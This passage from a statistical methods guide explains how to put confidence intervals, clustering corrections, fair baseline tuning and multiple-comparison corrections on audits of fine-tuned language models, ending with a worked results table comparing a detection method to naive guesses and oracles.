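The bootstrap is another common way to get an interval. The auditor draws 50 categories at random with replacement from the original 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the lead on the new list. The auditor repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep the method's and the guess's answers to a category together to preserve the pairing.

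The bootstrap works for almost any measure, but it can only reuse the categories in the sample. If a method got all 50 right, every resampled list would also be perfect. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100.

Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two paired accuracies. It adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of items before the usual calculation. This gives an interval of −3 to +22 points for the lead over the naive guess. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than an earlier Bayesian one. Either method is much better than reporting no interval, but Arawjo cites a survey of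 more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the labels. That matters in tests such as AuditBench, where a language model decides whether an auditor's guess was right. Arawjo shows that treating such verdicts as true can produce false findings even when the model usually agrees with people, and suggests having people label a random sample and using those labels to correct the results.

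#### Related items

The calculations so far assume that each category is a separate piece of evidence, but subject categories often aren't. A guesser who believes that removing biology damages all medical knowledge will flag every medical subject, and will be right or wrong about most of them together.

Suppose the five healthy categories that the guess wrongly flagged were all medical. One mistaken belief would then account for five of the method's seven wins. Counting those five as one disagreement changes the score from 7–2 to 3–2, with a p-value of 1.

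Miller recommends a less drastic correction, the clustered standard error, which allows for correlation between scores on items in the same group. In the example, it raises the standard error of the lead from 5.8 points to 9.9. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error three times the ordinary one. But Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items, so even 9.9 may be too low.

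An auditor who uses the bootstrap should resample whole groups. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

The problem is worse for sparse features. A dictionary may supply thousands of items, but they all come from one training run on one pair of models. If that run went unusually well, every feature benefits. Ten thousand features can give a precise estimate of how the method performed on this pair, but they are weak evidence about other pairs. To claim that a method works on fine-tuned models in general, researchers need several independently fine-tuned models and should count each model as one item.

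The 56 model organisms in AuditBench have 14 behaviours among them, so some are closely related and the number of independent cases is probably nearer to 14 than to 56.

### Tuning the baselines as hard as the method

If an auditor compares the best of many settings with a single guess, some of the method's lead comes from the extra attempts.

Suppose a method has 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 84%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 would score about 93% on average when tested on 50 categories. If a naive guesser had five prompts with the same true accuracy, the best of those would score about 90%. The method would appear to lead by three points although neither is better.

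The number of flags can also be tuned. The detection method is most accurate with seven flags, so if the auditor chose seven after seeing the labels, the guess should get its own best cut-off too. With that cut-off, five flags, the method's lead falls from ten points to four.

It would be better to tune both on separate data, ideally from another fine-tuning run with its own exam results. Splitting the 50 categories in half would leave only four or five damaged ones in each half, and both halves would share the quirks of one model.

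On the other run, the auditor can choose the method's layer and threshold, and the guesser's prompt and number of flags, with the same number of attempts for the method and the guesser. If the method's threshold depends on that run's results, the guesser should be given them too, since a list of what broke last time could help it a lot. The auditor then fixes both procedures and scores each once on the new audit.

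#### Several comparisons at once

The more baselines and measures a table has, the more likely a method is to win at least one comparison by chance. *evalci* therefore corrects for every comparison a researcher ran, including those left out of the paper. The correction is necessary if the researcher highlights whichever comparison came out best. A claim that the method beats every listed baseline needs no correction, because the method must pass every test.

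### A complete results table

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, come close to this standard in a test of four language models. The models sorted 253 answers by Japanese companies to investors' questions into five levels of commitment. Their accuracies ran from 54.2% to 61.7%. All four scored well above the 20% expected from a uniform guess, but the weakest scored below the 54.9% that always choosing the most common label would achieve. Only the best model's interval, 55.7% to 67.6%, lies entirely above 54.9%.

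The paper also reports paired intervals for every pair of models and corrects for the six comparisons. The largest gap, 7.5 points, had a p-value of 0.012 but was not significant after the correction. The dataset's description listed 94 examples while the file contained 253, so Chang and colleagues published a checksum of the file. They warn that their intervals would need recalculating if some rows are variants of others.

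Chang and colleagues put the smallest detectable difference at 5 to 7 points, which looks too low because Miller's formula gives 8 to 10 points with the disagreement rates they report.

The next table applies the same approach to the example audit, which has 50 categories, nine of them damaged (a prevalence of 18%). Brackets after an accuracy or a lead give 95% intervals, except for the two random guesses, where they give a range that covers at least 95% of runs. The seven-flag guess is assumed to be right in two of its eight disagreements with the method and wrong in the other six. The limited oracle must flag both or neither of two similar subjects, only one of which is damaged.

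| Answer | Flags (flag rate) | Correct flags | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Method's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-none rule | 0 (0%) | 0 | 82% (69 to 90) | undefined | 0% | 0 | 10 (−1 to 21) |
| Flag-all rule | 50 (100%) | 9 | 18% (10 to 31) | 18% | 100% | 0.31 | 74 (55 to 87) |
| Fair coin, average | 25 (50%) | 4.5 | 50% (36 to 64) | 18% | 50% | 0.26 | 42 |
| Random draw of seven, average | 7 (14%) | 1.26 | 73% (68 to 80) | 18% | 14% | 0.16 | 19 |
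| Method with random features, average | 7 (14%) | 3 | 80% | 43% | 33% | 0.38 | 12 |
| Naive guess, seven flags | 7 (14%) | 4 | 84% (71 to 92) | 57% | 44% | 0.50 | 8 (−4 to 19) |
| Naive guess, ten flags | 10 (20%) | 5 | 82% (69 to 90) | 50% | 56% | 0.53 | 10 (−3 to 22) |
| Detection method | 7 (14%) | 6 | 92% (81 to 97) | 86% | 67% | 0.75 | – |
| Limited oracle | 10 (20%) | 9 | 98% | 90% | 100% | 0.95 | −6 |
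| Oracle | 9 (18%) | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | −8 |

Fine-tuning damaged nine of 50 categories, and the method flagged seven, six of them correctly, for an accuracy of 92%. Luck is very unlikely to explain this score, because almost all random draws of seven categories score 80% or less. The method judged five more categories correctly than an empty list would have, but a lead of that size could still be due to chance. It also scored eight points higher than a guess based on the fine-tuning topic that flagged the same number of categories. The interval for that lead runs from −4 to 19 points, so the audit doesn't show that reading the activations helped, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The method missed three damaged categories and raised one false alarm, while an oracle limited to the same vocabulary would have made only one mistake.
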